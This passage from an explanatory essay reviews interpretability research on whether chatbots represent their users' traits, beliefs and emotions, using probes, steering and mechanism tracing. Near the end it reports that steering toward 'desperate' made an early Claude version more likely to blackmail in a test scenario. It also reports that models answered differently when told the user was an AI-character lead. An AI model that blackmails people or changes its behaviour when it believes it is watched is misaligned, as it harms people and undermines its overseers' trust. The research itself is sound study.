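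The largest difference between a character and a user is that a narrator describes the character. In a false-belief story, the narrator reports who was in the room, who saw what and who left, and the tester then asks about one particular belief. The tenant with the damp flat, by contrast, doesn't announce that she holds a false belief about her deposit. She may only ask for a more polite way to phrase her complaint, and the chatbot would have to infer from this and her earlier messages that she is afraid of losing the money. It would also have to notice, without being asked, that the belief matters for its reply. Models that pass the written tests have general knowledge of how beliefs arise and can apply it to a person someone else has described. Tests like the story about John and his cat don't show whether the models build up such a description of the person who is typing.

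## Measurements inside the system: what it records about its user

Researchers can check whether a chatbot builds up a description of its user by examining its activations, if the developer has published the network's parameters, as Meta has for its Llama models and Google for Gemma. They have looked mostly for traits such as age and gender, which are easy to label and don't change during a conversation.

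### How probes and steering work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot registers that a user is a novice. They collect conversations with novices and with experts, run each one through the network, and save the activations of one layer at the last token. In a fairly small chatbot, these are about 4,000 numbers. An automatic procedure then searches for weights that separate the two groups, without changing the chatbot itself. The resulting probe estimates

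p(novice) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers then test the probe on conversations it was not trained on.

Steering can use the same weights to change the activations. Adding a multiple of w to h raises the probe's estimate that the user is a novice, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. The network computes the rest of its answer from the changed activations. For example, let h be (1, 0.5), w be (2, −1) and b be 0. Then w·h is 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of 82% that the user is a novice. Subtracting w from h gives (−1, 1.5), and the probability falls to 3%. Subtracting w always lowers the probe's estimate, so the test is whether the chatbot now answers as it would answer an expert, for example by leaving out definitions.

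A successful probe proves little on its own either. The activations contain many traces of the user's words, and the network might not use what the probe finds, as happened in Laubrock's experiments.

### Age, gender, education and social class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both methods to a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They looked for the user's age, gender, education and social class. For training data, they had chatbots play users with a given trait, which yielded a few thousand conversations per trait. They then added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on the activations at that point. These probes identified the trait correctly in 94% to 98% of new conversations. Probes that used the end of the user's message instead reached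 91% to 96%.

A program that contains no language model can match these scores. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it identified the traits with 92% to 98% accuracy. The role-playing chatbots had instructions to write like someone with the trait, so their wording revealed it. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out a user model.

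Some probes pass this check. Other researchers trained a probe only on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, and it correctly judged 97% of Spanish–English translations. Garg's word counts did no better than chance on that task. A probe for a user's traits would be much better evidence if it carried over as well to conversations with quite different wording.

Steering avoids Garg's objection because the user's words stay the same. For each user trait, Chen and colleagues prepared 30 questions whose answers might depend on that trait, then steered the chatbot by changing its activations while it answered. The answers changed to suit the new trait. In a trial with 19 people, the chatbot's record of their traits was right 78% of the time after six turns, though less often for women. When the record was wrong, the chatbot could still fit its answers to the record instead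 of the person.

The follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), examined several chatbots. Chen and colleagues first measured how a user's traits affected the activations, then how those changes affected the answers. This method, called causal mediation analysis, tests whether a cue influences the answer through the record. They found that the record played a causal role in every chatbot they tested.

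### Removing the record

If adding a record changes the chatbot's answers, the chatbot can respond to such a record. Researchers can test whether it relies on one in ordinary use by removing the record.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried this with pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one conversation, the user dropped hints such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games, while in the other, the corresponding remarks were neutral. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested five chatbots with 50 pairs for each of nine groups and measured how much the activations differed within each pair.

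Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five chatbots. For these groups, the recommended films tended to change more in the pairs whose activations differed more. The study's highest correlation, 0.87, was for hints that the user was Asian, in one of the Llama models. Hints that the user was white did not significantly change any chatbot's recommendations, and the correlation for those hints was weak. By itself, the correlation could just mean that some hints alter the text more than others and therefore have a larger effect on everything the network computes from it.

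The more informative step was to remove the difference. Let u be the average direction in which the hint moved the activations, scaled to length 1. The researchers replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u,

which removes the part of h that lies along u and keeps the rest. In three chatbots, this often suppressed the effect of the hint on the films while largely preserving the chatbot's scores on general tests. It often worked better than telling the chatbot to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased the stereotyping. The chatbots had therefore been using these signals to choose films.

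Removing one trait while leaving another alone was harder, and worked only for some models and traits. When a conversation hinted at two traits, the internal signals were roughly the sum of those for each trait, but the films changed 28% to 38% less than the two separate effects combined. This may be partly because a list of five films has little room for both.

### Revealed beliefs

If a chatbot mistakes a woman for a man and advises her accordingly, a probe that outputs "man" has correctly identified what the chatbot recorded about her. A researcher who scores the probe against her actual gender will count that output as an error.

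In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compare readings from inside the chatbot with its *revealed belief*, which is what its answers take for granted about the user. To find it, they add follow-up questions whose answers depend on the trait being measured. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Another language model judges what each answer assumes, and the researchers combine these judgements.

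In their account, a user model is something one can read from the activations that meets two conditions:

- *Consistency:* the reading matches the revealed belief.
- *Control:* if researchers change the activations so that the reading changes from one value to another, the chatbot's answers change to fit the new value.

Choi and colleagues accept that more than one way of reading the activations could meet both conditions, and that there may be no single "true" record. They care more about predicting what the chatbot will do.

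The researchers trained a copy of the chatbot to answer questions about the original's activations, such as which nationality it attributes to the user, instead of training a separate probe for each trait. They tested this decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. To find the revealed belief about gender, they had a small Llama model write an encyclopedia-style fact box and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations in which both texts gave the user the same gender.

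The decoder matched the user's actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the chatbot directly. Most of these users were either men or women, so 61% is not far above chance, and the chatbot had little accurate information about their gender. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief in 73% of cases, which was higher than the score of a probe trained on the users' actual gender. The decoder's output therefore reflected something in the activations that corresponded to the chatbot's own assumption, whether or not that assumption was true.

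In the same study, two decoders read users' traits about equally well, but one was more reliable for controlling the chatbot's answers. One decoder received activations from a single middle layer, and the other received them from all layers. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder's answer changed. With the all-layer decoder, the chatbot's answers usually changed too, but with the single-layer decoder they often didn't.

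Choi and colleagues also changed the network using a separate method. They identified the individual units that most influenced its assumptions about a user's country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up the units for one country made the chatbot more likely to assume that country. The decoder's readings moved in the same direction, although its training had included no such changes. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the decoder's answers are an accident of its training.

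A revealed belief depends on how one asks for it. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the earlier conversation, so they chose fact boxes and obituaries instead. For the larger Llama model, they found no questions about gender that were neutral enough.

### Reading a record and writing it back

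Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, made control part of the training. Their method uses two copies of the same chatbot and leaves the parameters of both unchanged:

1. After a conversation, the chatbot answers multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of its user, such as gender, income and trust in AI. The researchers record the probability b that it gives to each option, averaged over different wordings and orders.
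2. The first copy receives the conversation. A *read map*, a table of numbers called A, compresses about 4,000 of its activations, h, into 128 numbers: v = Ah.
3. The second copy receives only a question about the user, without the conversation. A *write map*, B, expands the 128 numbers to full length and adds them to the second copy's own activations, s, so that these become s + Bv.
4. An automatic procedure adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers, b̂, resemble the answers given with the full conversation.

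The measure of error in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b_i log(b_i / b̂_i),

averaged over conversations and traits. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that the chatbot, having received the conversation, gives an 80% probability that the user went to university. If the second copy gives 50%, the error is about 0.19. The second copy never receives the conversation, so whatever it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

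The researchers then tried to change these answers. To change a user's recorded gender from male to female, they subtracted the average v for users the chatbot classified as male from the average for those it classified as female, then added the result to the activations through the write map. They tested 86 such changes on 50 items each. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 78% of the answers changed to the intended value. Ordinary steering, which uses differences between the raw activations, changed 21%, and random directions of the same size changed 13%.

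The comparison with random directions shows that an arbitrary disturbance of the network would not have had this effect. The advantage over ordinary steering is less surprising, because the write map was trained to influence answers to this kind of multiple-choice question. It was also smaller in the other two chatbots, at 23 and 13 percentage points. The researchers give examples outside the multiple-choice format in which this kind of intervention changed the main character of a story or the film that the chatbot recommended. They also found that a chatbot's record of its user can affect whether it refuses a request, as did *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*.

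The changes were not very precise. When the researchers changed one trait in the Llama model, its answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average. Some of this could be sensible, because someone who learns that a user is richer than expected may also revise a guess about the user's education. But 37% seems too high to be explained this way, which suggests that the network doesn't store the traits as separate entries.

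Holmov and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of training probes on messages in which users state a trait outright, then applying those probes to conversations in which users don't state it. The table gives the results for the Llama model as macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give rare categories as much weight as common ones.

| Probe trained on | Explicit statements | Natural conversations |
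|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A probe that detects almost perfectly when a user has typed "I'm a woman" can therefore be poor at detecting what the chatbot assumes when the user makes no such statement. Part of the drop may come from a change in what counts as correct. In the natural conversations, the correct answer was whatever the chatbot chose in the multiple-choice questions, which had no option for "no opinion".

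All three chatbots also had a default user. When the researchers averaged the records of all conversations, the result described a man from Europe with a middle income and no interest in politics. Most of these readings were uncertain, but the male default seems inconsistent with the female characters that Llama 3.1 wrote for Choi and colleagues. When a chatbot has little information about the user, its assumption about gender may depend more on the question than on the user.

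### Guesses from stereotypes

A language model learns which traits go together from text that people wrote, and it applies this knowledge to its user. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that the more women work in an occupation in the United States, the more female the models' representation of a user who mentioned that job tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.87 for the Chinese model Qwen3. For OLMo 2, whose training data are public, the representations also followed how often women appeared in each occupation in those data.

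Some of these guesses are hard to call mistakes. If nine out of ten nurses are women and a user mentions being a nurse, the best available estimate is a 90% probability that the user is a woman. That guess will still be wrong for every male nurse, and it becomes a real fault if the system keeps it after a user has made clear that he is a man.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 artificial conversations and three chatbots. Some users gave no information about themselves but mentioned things that people associate with a particular group. After six rounds, probes on the Gemma model classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

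When asked outright, the chatbots almost never named the group that the stereotypes suggested, but their other answers revealed more. After one such conversation, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. This also answers a doubt about the probes, because Neplenbroek and colleagues had trained them on explicit introductions, and probes trained that way did badly in Holmov's comparison.

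Other users stated their gender at the start and then talked about interests associated with another gender, such as a man who likes designing clothes. In Llama, the probes usually found the stated gender, but for some combinations they found the wrong one in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma did worse, and its answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often. The users never repeated or corrected anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots would ignore a correction.

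Simple arithmetic shows how such an error could arise. Suppose a user says "I'm a man", and the system multiplies the odds that he is one by 1,000. If the odds were even before, they are now 1,000 to 1. He then mentions six interests, each four times as common among women as among men. If the system treats each as independent evidence, it divides the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096, which leaves a probability of only 20% that he is a man. The system should not count the interests separately, because a man who designs clothes is also more likely than other men to enjoy sewing. It should also give his plain statement far more weight. Nobody has shown that chatbots make the error in this way, but a network that learned to add up cues would be prone to it.

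Steering towards the stated identity corrected the record well, making the right group the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations for every chatbot. Steering towards "no information", for users who hadn't stated an identity, worked less well and often made the chatbots mention the stereotyped group more. With very strong steering, the answers consisted only of the group's name. Some of the effect of steering may therefore come from making certain words more likely, without changing what the system represents about the user.

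Very small cues can shift a model's estimate of its user. In an August 2026 experiment with 520 pairs of messages that differed in a single feature, adding an emoji moved a small Llama model's gender estimate more than any other kind of edit. It switched the estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The same model gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 50%. Each phrase changed the odds by a factor of roughly 16, in opposite directions. This resembles the updating rule for novices and experts, but the model gives "as a mum of three" too little weight, because hardly anyone except a mother writes that. It also rated "My husband and I" as slightly more likely to come from a man than a neutral message. These are single phrases in a small model, but they suggest that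 its gender estimate responds partly to male words, whoever they refer to.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to rule out this problem by training their probes on messages that also mentioned other people with different traits, such as "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe could succeed only by distinguishing the user's trait from the neighbour's. The probes were very accurate in the three larger models, so those models keep some information about whose trait it is, at least when the user states it plainly.

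Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial systems, because the companies don't publish the parameters. But the systems' behaviour suggests that they keep similar records. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context. But it recommended stereotypically male jobs more often when its stored notes mentioned a sport associated with men than when they mentioned one associated with women.

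Some systems also answer differently depending on who the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, told 24 models that they were talking to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. When asked whether they would really act as they had said, 22 of the models answered less confidently than they did with ordinary users. The newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned her identity in their written reasoning. These results show that the models' answers depend on the user's name, but not what the models represent about her, since a name could affect the answer through a fairly direct association.

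### Whether a wrong record is still a model

A system that takes a man for a woman because he likes clothes can still have a model of him, just as a town map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is still a map of that town. Unlike a blank sheet, the map can be used to predict how people who rely on it will go wrong. The records in these experiments are wrong in the same way. If researchers know that a chatbot has recorded a user as a woman, they can predict mistakes in its advice that they couldn't predict from the user's real gender.

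A better objection is that the record isn't about the user. Perhaps mentioning clothing design makes "female" words more likely, and these make certain films more likely, without any part of the process referring to a person. The reading of "my husband and I" as male fits this explanation, as does the 37% spillover between traits. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could tell the user from the neighbour. Holmov and colleagues' edits to the record also changed answers to multiple-choice questions and, in some examples, a story's main character or a recommended film. Effects on such different outputs would make sense if the network forms an estimate once and uses it for many predictions, though a few examples can't rule out separate word associations.

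Another test, from Buckner's proposal in the debate about animals, is whether a system changes how it treats its cues when it learns more. Once a user has stated his gender, the system should stop treating his hobbies as evidence of it. Llama came fairly close to this and Gemma often didn't, so the answer differs between chatbots and probably between traits.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that these systems have a model of their users in some sense. They keep a record of users' traits, and it affects their answers. But the record consists mostly of broad categories that researchers chose in advance, and it would look much the same for thousands of people. A chatbot that records the tenant as a woman with a modest income who works as a nurse still has no record of her fear that another complaint will cost her the deposit.

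## Measurements inside the system: beliefs and emotions of the people in a conversation

Unlike a person's occupation, their beliefs and emotions can easily change during a conversation. A nurse who is afraid of losing a deposit, for example, may stop being afraid as soon as someone tells her that the money is safe. To find a record of such a state in the network, researchers have to separate it from the facts and from what the network is preparing for its own reply. Most researchers have started with characters in short stories, because the text then determines what each character believes.

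### A character's belief and the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to the end of each story and ran the text through Mistral-7B, a small chatbot model. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think so.

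| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor agrees | False, and Noor disagrees |
| Noor misses the swap | True, but Noor disagrees | False, but Noor agrees |

Noor's view is harder for a probe to read than the facts, because it depends on the combination of which milk the statement named and whether Noor saw the swap. A probe of this kind only adds up weighted activations. If the network recorded these two facts only separately, the probe could get at most three of the four cells right. A score well above 75% therefore suggests that the network has already combined them.

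Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many small units that carry out attention. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads detected nothing about Noor's view, but those on a small group in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time. This is not far above 75%, and these were the best heads out of about a thousand.

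Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers pushed the best heads in the direction that meant "true for the character, false in fact". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. It answered both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%, so it had not simply switched to answering as if characters were always mistaken. The results don't rule out such a switch in DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but it answered both versions correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 37% before.

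*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 models of very different sizes. A probe could read the facts with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Accuracy for the character's belief reached about 60% in the largest Pythia model and 80% in a medium-sized Llama 2. Post-training raised belief accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, so these representations don't come from recorded text alone.

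The belief codes are also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement made the character's belief harder to read, and so did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. A phrase explaining that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped, but it generally lowered accuracy too. The facts remained readable at around 95% or better. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), a later version of the study, added control tasks and concluded that the belief codes are more than by-products of accidental correlations. But if a few meaningless tokens can make Noor's belief harder to read, the system's record of it is a poor basis for predicting what she will do.

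### The lookback mechanism

Probes can find a belief without revealing how the network arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the procedure in Llama-3-70B, using very simple stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? According to the researchers, the network proceeds roughly as follows:

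1. It gives each character, object and drink a marker for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, together with coffee's own marker. At "beer", it does the same for Bob and the bottle.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last token. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the marker "second drink".
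4. In later layers, attention uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. To test their account, they copied the activations at the last token from a second story into the first. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Copying the activations after layer 56 changed the answer to the first story from "coffee" to "tea", while copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer".

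Beer is the wrong answer to both stories. It makes sense only if the copied activations represented "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. An association between Carla, cups and hot drinks would not produce that answer.

So far, the network only needs to track who filled what, which an ordinary database could do. Beliefs matter when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, because he should then know about the coffee. Otherwise, the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". The researchers found that the network marks the sentence about who can see whom, and that later tokens carry a matching marker, which attention uses to retrieve information about the observed character. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only one of the two markers did not affect the answer. Changing both together did, as one would expect if they have to match.

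This method suits a system that learns to predict text, because the system processes the story before the question appears. Labelling each item and retrieving it later takes less work than calculating in advance what every character thinks about every object. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, though they examined only 80 stories of each kind, all of them stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

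People state many of their beliefs, so a system doesn't always have to infer them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the network stores both colours in the same format. A change to the activations that altered answers about Anna's belief also altered answers about reality, 87% to 95% as strongly. The network distinguishes the two only at the question, where another part of the activations acts like a switch between what Anna believes and what is true.

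The researchers copied this switch from a text about a different object in a different colour. The network's answer then changed from the real colour to the believed one, or the reverse, but always used the colours in the text it was reading. When they removed the belief switch from a model called OLMo 2, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

A probe alone would have been misleading here. In one of the models, a probe at the colour word could be used to determine with perfect accuracy whether the word was in the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the part of the activations at that word that controlled the answer did not encode this difference.

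A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the result to counterfactual, fictional and past situations, which use the same storage and a shared switch. The network apparently handles "what Anna thinks" much as it handles "what happens in the novel", with machinery that isn't specific to minds. It could still be modelling Anna's belief this way, since a false belief is, among other things, a version of the world that differs from the real one. The belief is Anna's because it depends on what she has seen or heard. Steele and colleagues tested this dependence with stories in which two people paint a cup and a third sees only one of them. When they changed which painter the observer saw, the network's answer about the observer's belief changed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, adding similar information hardly ever changed it. The experiments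 used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a handful of sentence patterns, so the mechanism may differ in larger systems or in ordinary prose.

### A grid world on video

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar codes in multimodal models. They generated 1,296 short videos of a 10-by-7 grid with three rooms and two simple figures, and wrote a text for each video. A closed door blocks a figure's view but not the viewer's, so whether a figure has a false belief depends on whether its door was open at the right moment.

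In two small video models, probes on many attention heads could detect whether a stated belief was correct from the figure's point of view. Steering these heads improved the models' answers, but not by enough to show good reasoning about beliefs. The share of scenes for which a model answered both versions correctly rose from 0.8% to 22% in one model and from 23.6% to 31.2% in the other. Random guessing between two answers would get both versions right 25% of the time.

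GPT-4o, whose activations the researchers couldn't inspect, answered every false-belief question correctly when it received video and text. It answered only 6.2% of the true-belief questions correctly, compared with 99.9% for people. It responded almost as if every door were closed, even when it was given a clear view of an open one.

### What a user believes

In a conversation, no narrator reports what the user has seen. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, a small study published as a blog post, Kamdar (2025) tried to find users' beliefs in simulated chats with Qwen3-8B. The study used 121 statements that people are often wrong about, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from space." Another language model played a user who believed the statement, disbelieved it or was unsure, but didn't say so outright. The conversation then moved to something unrelated for three to six turns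 before the user returned to the subject with a neutral question.

At the end of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time for statements it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only word counts was right 57.9% of the time, and guessing would be right a third of the time. After the user's first message, before the detour, word counts alone had reached 86.4%. The detour made word counts much less accurate, but the belief could still be read from the activations.

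Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the part of the first message that had revealed the belief. The probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, even after retraining, while the accuracy of a second probe, which read whether the statement was true, stayed above 80%. The last token could still draw on everything in between, including the chatbot's first reply. If the network had carried the user's belief forward through those turns in a form that a simple probe can read, the first probe's accuracy should have fallen less. The result fits a lookback better than a running record, though blocking attention so broadly can't rule out a record in a form that is harder to read.

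The attempts to change the user's recorded belief were inconclusive. Steering sometimes changed the tone or length of the answers, but not reliably, and copying activations between conversations had no consistent effect. The direction that separated believers from disbelievers also differed greatly from one statement to the next, which Kamdar took as a sign that the network has no easily accessible general code for a user's beliefs. But the probe worked on new statements, so the conversations must have had something in common. There were only four conversations for each belief about each statement, so noise could easily have hidden a shared direction. The study shows that a user's belief can be read from the activations, but not that this recorded belief affects the reply.

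### Emotion directions in Claude

Emotions raise another problem, because a chatbot's reply has its own emotional tone. A code for sadness might represent the user's sadness or the sympathetic reply that the network is about to produce.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. They then ran the stories through the network and averaged its activations. The direction for an emotion e is

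v_e = (average over stories about e) − (average over all emotions).

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. To measure how strongly an emotion is present at some point in a conversation, they checked how far the activations at that point go in the emotion's direction.

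To test whether such a measure responds only to emotional words, researchers wrote messages that differed in a single number. In one example, a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the reply and the "calm" direction became less active. These changes must therefore have depended on what the dose meant.

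In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more of the drug. The "terrified" direction was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, even while the network was processing the user's cheerful message. Anyone who used this direction to gauge the user's mood would get it badly wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as an assessment of the situation.

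To separate the user's emotions from those of the reply, the researchers took measurements at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply. They wrote eight messages to which a good answer would have a different tone from the message itself, such as one from a user who finds AI frightening. The emotions measured at the two points were only weakly correlated (0.11). Those measured just before the reply predicted its tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those measured at the end of the user's message (0.59). These directions thus mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next.

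The emotion directions do depend on context. In one test, a user said in one version of a message that their ten-year marriage had been going really well lately, and in another that it had been going really badly. Both versions then mentioned a big anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" direction was more active before the reply when the marriage was going well. In another test, a text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each person again. At the second mention, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. This looks much like the retrieval that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs, though the emotion study did not trace the steps in the same detail.

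### The present speaker and the other speaker

The original directions track the emotion of the current speaker, so Sofroniew and colleagues searched separately for a representation of the other party's emotion. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned at random to each speaker, so that an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then looked for the person's emotion in the activations during the assistant's turns, and for the assistant's emotion during the person's turns.

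They found two sets of directions, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and one for the emotion of the other party. To compare two directions a and b, one can calculate their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal. For the same emotion, the direction for the present speaker and the one for the other speaker were nearly orthogonal. The network can therefore represent that the user is angry while the assistant is calm, without one reading interfering with the other. While Claude's reply is being generated, the user is the other speaker, so this is the kind of code that a record of the user's feelings would need.

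The same directions represent the user's emotion when the assistant speaks and the assistant's emotion when the user speaks, so they represent the other speaker's emotion, whoever that is. They reappeared when the researchers renamed the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". This seems a reasonable way to build a record of someone's feelings, since people also use one idea of anger for everybody they know. In a group chat, however, there would be several other speakers, and the network would need some further way to connect each emotion with the right person. The directions also seem to include something about how the present speaker might react, so they don't represent only the other person's emotion.

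There is stronger evidence that the original directions affect Claude's behavior than that a record of the user does. Steering with "desperate" made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, but this doesn't show that Claude's reply depends on how the user feels. Anthropic points out that none of this evidence shows that Claude feels anything.

The researchers also looked for a lasting code for a character's mood, one that would stay active when the conversation turned to something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about unrelated things. Depending on the type of dialogue, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Sofroniew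 and colleagues concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that a lasting record, if one exists, may take a more complicated form or consist of information stored at points throughout the conversation, which attention can retrieve when needed.

### Is a state worked out afresh a model?

Kamdar's blocked message and the failed search for a lasting mood suggest that the network keeps no running record of the user's state of mind, or at least none that simple probes can find. It seems to infer that state from the conversation when needed. Whether this counts as a model of the user depends partly on what "model" means, but the answer also affects what to expect from a chatbot.

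One ship's navigator might keep a pin on the chart and move it every hour, while another keeps only a log of speeds and headings and calculates the ship's position when the captain asks.

One can argue that the second navigator has no model of where the ship is, only a log and the skill to use it. A chatbot would likewise have only a transcript and general knowledge of people. A box of someone's letters is not a model of the writer, even if a good reader could form one from it. The difference also matters in practice. If nobody asks for the position, the second navigator won't notice that the ship is approaching rocks. A friend with a lasting sense of your mood may notice that a cheerful message doesn't fit, even with no reason to check. Separate calculations can also disagree, so a chatbot's estimate of the user at one point may not match its estimate a page later.

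The opposing argument is that a model can be temporary, because what matters is what it is used for. A doctor who remembers none of her patients but reads the file before each appointment can still take a patient's fear of needles into account. During the appointment, she has a model of the patient by any ordinary standard. A representation, as defined earlier, has to carry information and be used as such, but it doesn't have to last for any particular length of time. A chatbot also repeats its calculations for every token it produces, so the gaps between them are tiny.

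The network also doesn't start from nothing each time. In Prakash's stories, it stored the markers at "coffee" before any question arrived, and attention could use them later. This is more like a navigator who writes intermediate positions in the margin of the log. It can even work better than the pin, which stays in the wrong place until someone moves it. If the tenant writes that the landlord has returned her deposit, the network can draw on both this message and her earlier worry.

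The second argument is more convincing for beliefs, at least in simple stories, where researchers have changed the stored information and seen the answers change as predicted. A record that affects the answers in this way is a model of someone's present state of mind, even if it is short-lived. The evidence is incomplete for the beliefs of actual users, because no one has yet shown in the same way that the record affects the reply. It would be misleading to say that Claude keeps track of a user's emotions if this means that part of the network holds the user's mood throughout the conversation.

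It matters more to the tenant whether the network retrieves her worry when she asks only for a politer letter. Kamdar's result is mildly encouraging, because the users' belief was readable even though their last question was neutral. But that question returned to the subject of the belief, and a request about politeness may not lead back to the deposit at all. Once the message about the deposit no longer fits into the context window, the network can retrieve her worry only if a memory feature has saved it.

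## Listening tests: tone of voice against words

When a tenant tells a voice assistant "No, it's fine, I'll leave it", a shaky voice may be the only sign that she is worried. Whether the assistant can take this into account depends first on how her voice reaches the language model.

### Two routes from voice to language model

In some voice assistants, called cascades, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. The transcript of "it's fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) checked what Whisper, a speech recognition program, keeps in its transcripts. In 150 test calls where it mattered who was speaking or how they spoke, the transcripts contained none of the added hesitations and repetitions. They also left out 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone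 telling the caller what to say.

Other systems encode the sound itself. A neural network called an encoder converts short stretches of sound into vectors, and a smaller component, the projector, converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors along with any text, so tone can affect the answer.

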